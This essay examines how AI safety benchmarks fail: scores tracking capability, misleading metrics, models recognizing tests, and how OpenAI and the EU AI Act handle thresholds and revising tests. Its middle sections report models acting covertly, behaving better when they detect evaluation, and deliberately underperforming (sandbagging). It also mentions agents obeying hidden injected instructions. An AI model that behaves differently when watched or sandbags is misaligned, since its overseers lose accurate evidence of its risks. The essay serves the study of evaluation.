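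The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 95.5%, so comparing models by Brier score mostly reflects their accuracy. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.09, which is better.

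Ren and colleagues want the makers of safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability. An improvement in safety can be real even when that correlation is high. If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, its users are safer. But safety researchers can't take credit for an improvement that would have come anyway from a larger model. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also produce one.

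*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* extended this work in 2026 with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed. Correlations among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks, and among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content were sometimes close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior tended to correlate more strongly with capability than with each other, and for privacy and unsafe behavior the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

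BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

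Well-made benchmarks can still agree only weakly, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies. Scores for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) can even conflict. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for refusal and the worst possible score for over-refusal, which is a good reason to report both.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at tests for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

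F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives it a score of 0.69. That beats five of the 21 real models, though the program can't tell a safe record from an unsafe one.

Wang and colleagues also found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89 out of 1. It scored 0.32, the second-lowest, on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, and doesn't count refusals separately. A small model may therefore look safe partly because it isn't competent enough to do much harm. A developer who chose Llama-3.1-8B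 as the safest agent based on that score alone could be badly wrong about its safety.

### Models that recognize a test

A safety test can also fail because the model works out that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study done with OpenAI, counted how often models mentioned being evaluated in the reasoning they write before they answer. The share of samples that mentioned evaluation rose from 2.0% in an early version of a model to 20.6% in a late version, both from one experimental OpenAI training run. The run was meant only to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the increase was a side effect.

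The same study trained OpenAI's o3 to follow rules against deception. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases, while mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Experiments on the model's reasoning showed that thinking about being evaluated made o3 less likely to act covertly. So part of the improvement may have come from recognizing tests, but probably not all of it, since o3 often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and models sometimes misbehaved even when they had guessed correctly.

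A simple calculation shows how recognition weakens the inference from a test to real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes a share r of tests, evaluators will observe a rate of

10% × (1 − r) + 1% × r

When r, the share of test situations the model takes to be tests, is 20%, testers observe an overall misbehavior rate of 8.2%. If further training raises r to 90%, they observe 1.9%. Misbehavior seems to have fallen by more than three-quarters, but the rate is still 10% in situations the model takes to be real.

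Counting how often models mention being tested may also miss most of their awareness of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated less often than the older Opus 4.5 (2.3% compared with 11.0%). But when asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 detected 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Anthropic warned, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this wasn't yet distorting results much. For a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant awareness that the model doesn't always mention.

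Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes behavior, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that in open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), stated awareness had little effect on benchmark answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. In other research, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning a test. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, so a developer can't assume that an effect that was small in one model will be small in another.

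*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Volkswagen's engineers deliberately caused the same problem by writing software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. The article also cites a report by the US standards institute NIST, which found that companies and agencies put far more effort into testing AI before release than into monitoring it afterwards. Records of real use can reveal harm that a recognizable test misses, but only after people have been exposed to it.

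Recognition can also undermine tests of dangerous capabilities. Eriksson and colleagues discuss research showing that developers can make a model deliberately underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging. If a model might be sandbagging, failing even an easy test does not rule out the capability.

### Is there an answer key for ethics?

Better tests can't help if there are no correct answers to score against. In a 2022 philosophical critique cited by Eriksson and colleagues, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that ethics has no agreed ground truth, so nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical a system is. Anyone can check the answer key for an arithmetic benchmark, but the key for a moral question can only record what some group of people believes, so the benchmark measures agreement with that group.

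Moral questions may have right answers even though people disagree about them, just as people once disagreed about the shape of the Earth. But a benchmark maker needs a way to find those answers that people who disagree would accept, and on many moral questions nobody has one. The argument is therefore strong against a score labeled "ethical" even if moral truths exist. It also fits the result for the ETHICS benchmark, since a model can learn which answers most people would approve of, as it learns other facts, without being inclined to act on those answers.

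The argument is much weaker against tests for a defined harm. Evaluators can check the logs to see whether an agent transferred money without permission, revealed a patient's records or broke into a server. People with very different moral views can agree on whether it did. They could still disagree about whether the action was wrong in a particular case, but a company that has promised its customers it will prevent such actions doesn't need to settle that.

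Many benchmarks fall in between, because people agree on the facts but not on which facts constitute the harm. In one DecodingTrust test, a model predicts from a person's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and is scored on how equal its predictions are across groups. A model that has learned about existing inequality may make unequal predictions and so score worse. Unequal predictions are a fault if fairness means giving each group the same predictions, but they may not be if it means being equally accurate for everyone. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument applies to the choice between these definitions, but once someone has chosen one, the score can be right or wrong.

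People also rely on values when they decide which errors matter. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin cancer detection app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy would also be 99.8% accurate. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which almost no patient would. Even undisputed facts about who has melanoma don't determine how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis.

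### A fixed threshold and a changing test

Developers turn such judgments into thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which they must act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, sets a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

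On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. On September 1, it declared that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI had new evidence by then and was still using the same definition.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws. That score couldn't settle whether Astra met the threshold, because the threshold is about unknown flaws and the model might have seen the known ones in training. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts then had it work on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

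This is an example of a revisable test serving a fixed threshold. OpenAI defined Critical by what a model can do, not by a score, so it could replace a benchmark that was no longer useful without changing the threshold. If it had defined Critical as 90% on ExploitBench, it would have had to choose between relying on a possibly contaminated score and changing the threshold just as a model reached it.

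A threshold stated in words leaves more room for judgment, however. The first condition refers to "many" well-protected systems, but the expert work that OpenAI describes covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's conclusion is plausible, since a model that can defeat both could probably defeat others, but it is an extrapolation. OpenAI judged against its own commercial interest here, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two systems aren't many.

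After a model crosses the threshold, the release decision depends on a second set of tests, which measure its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. Astra clearly did better than Sol, but the 8.5% it didn't refuse matters more for deciding whether to release it. OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model doesn't refuse. It concluded that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough, and released Astra on September 3. No refusal rate could have settled that by itself, because a test can't measure how much risk is acceptable.

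### Who has to prove what

OpenAI tightened its controls in August, before it had established that Astra was dangerous. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. In effect, anyone who wanted to treat Astra as safe had to show that it was. If the rule had required proof of danger first, the work could have continued without the new controls for more than three weeks.

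Whether this is reasonable depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, H the harm from wrongly treating it as safe, and D the cost of unnecessary precautions. Taking precautions has the lower expected cost if pH is greater than (1 − p)D, or

p > D / (D + H)

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as the delay, precautions make sense once p exceeds 1%. If the two are equally bad, p has to exceed 50%. People who disagree about the burden of proof may agree about the test results but disagree about H.

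A developer required to rule out every possible danger could never release anything, because clean results never bring the probability to zero. "Cannot rule out" is also vague, since it could describe a chance of 1% or 40%. Developers could address both problems by stating in advance which results would count as ruling a danger out. Otherwise, how people treat an inconclusive result depends on who has the burden of proof. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory, for example, is reassuring if someone has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety.

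Mougan and colleagues suggest testing in stages. Evaluators start with cheap, easy tests and can stop if a model clearly fails them. If it passes, or the results are unclear, they move on to longer and more realistic tests until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Developers of weak models can then meet the burden of proof cheaply, and evaluators run the expensive tests only on models that might be dangerous. This works only if models perform as well as they can on the tests, so developers of models that can detect when they are being tested may need other evidence.

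### How European law provides for revision

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers but mostly leaves open how to measure whether they have met them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine and policing, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, "accuracy" means how well a system does the task it was designed for, and the law names no metric or minimum score. Providers must list the metrics they used and justify them. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. European standards bodies are writing a standard on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU has adopted such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply, though they may show compliance in another way.

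Because the details are in standards, experts can update them without amending the law. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to describe procedures and avoid hard value judgments, such as how many missed melanomas are acceptable. Providers will then make those judgments themselves, at least until an authority or a court disagrees.

For general-purpose models, the Act does set a numerical threshold. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Annex XIII lists other criteria the Commission can use to classify a model, including its benchmark results. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add to the benchmarks when technology changes, for example when developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The 10²⁵ figure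 is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, so it makes sense that the law treats it as provisional. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider.

Regulators have a burden too. Under EU law, their demands must be proportionate, and Mougan and colleagues work out what this means for risk evaluations:

- **Suitable.** The evaluation must reveal something useful about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
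- **Necessary.** No other evaluation that is at least as effective should be less of a burden on the provider.
- **Balanced.** The burden shouldn't clearly outweigh the benefit, given the model's risks and the provider's size.

They apply the criteria to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap but unrealistic. BountyBench more closely resembles the work of security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. Each can be the right choice, depending on how dangerous the model seems.

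These criteria also provide a legal reason to revise tests. A saturated benchmark is no longer sensitive, so a regulator who kept requiring it would impose a burden and get little information in return. Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good method for measuring how informative an evaluation is or weighing that against its burden. Until such a method exists, regulators and companies can reach different conclusions from the same criteria.

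### Expiring tests and stable rules

Issues in Science and Technology goes further and recommends a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, under which a benchmark expires unless someone periodically checks that it still works. The article argues that all such measures decay as developers optimize for them, which is what Goodhart's law predicts. Without an expiry date, nobody has to defend a test, so a regulator may keep using it long after it has stopped detecting anything.

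Regulated companies can reasonably object to changing the tests. Suppose a firm spends nine months preparing a medical system for one test, and the regulator replaces the test a month before the firm applies. The firm has to start again, while a competitor that applied earlier is already selling a similar product. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily than small ones. Frequent changes would also give regulators more chances to favor or punish particular firms, and make it hard to compare this year's products with last year's.

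This is a strong argument only against unpredictable revision, since firms can plan for changes they know about. The US Food and Drug Administration already asks firms for advance notice of this kind, in a plan stating how an AI medical device will change after approval and how those changes will be checked. Regulators could likewise publish a schedule for reviewing their tests and let firms that have started on one version finish with it.

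Some revisions can't wait for the schedule. If researchers discover that models recognize a safety test and behave better in it, regulators who gave a year's notice of a change would spend that year basing approvals on bad evidence. They could instead keep the duty and the threshold unchanged and ask for additional evidence immediately, as OpenAI did when it doubted ExploitBench. They would also have to keep some new test items secret, which limits how much notice firms can get. A sunset clause requires someone with the money and staff to revalidate the test, because if the test lapses, the regulator still has a threshold but can't tell who has crossed it.
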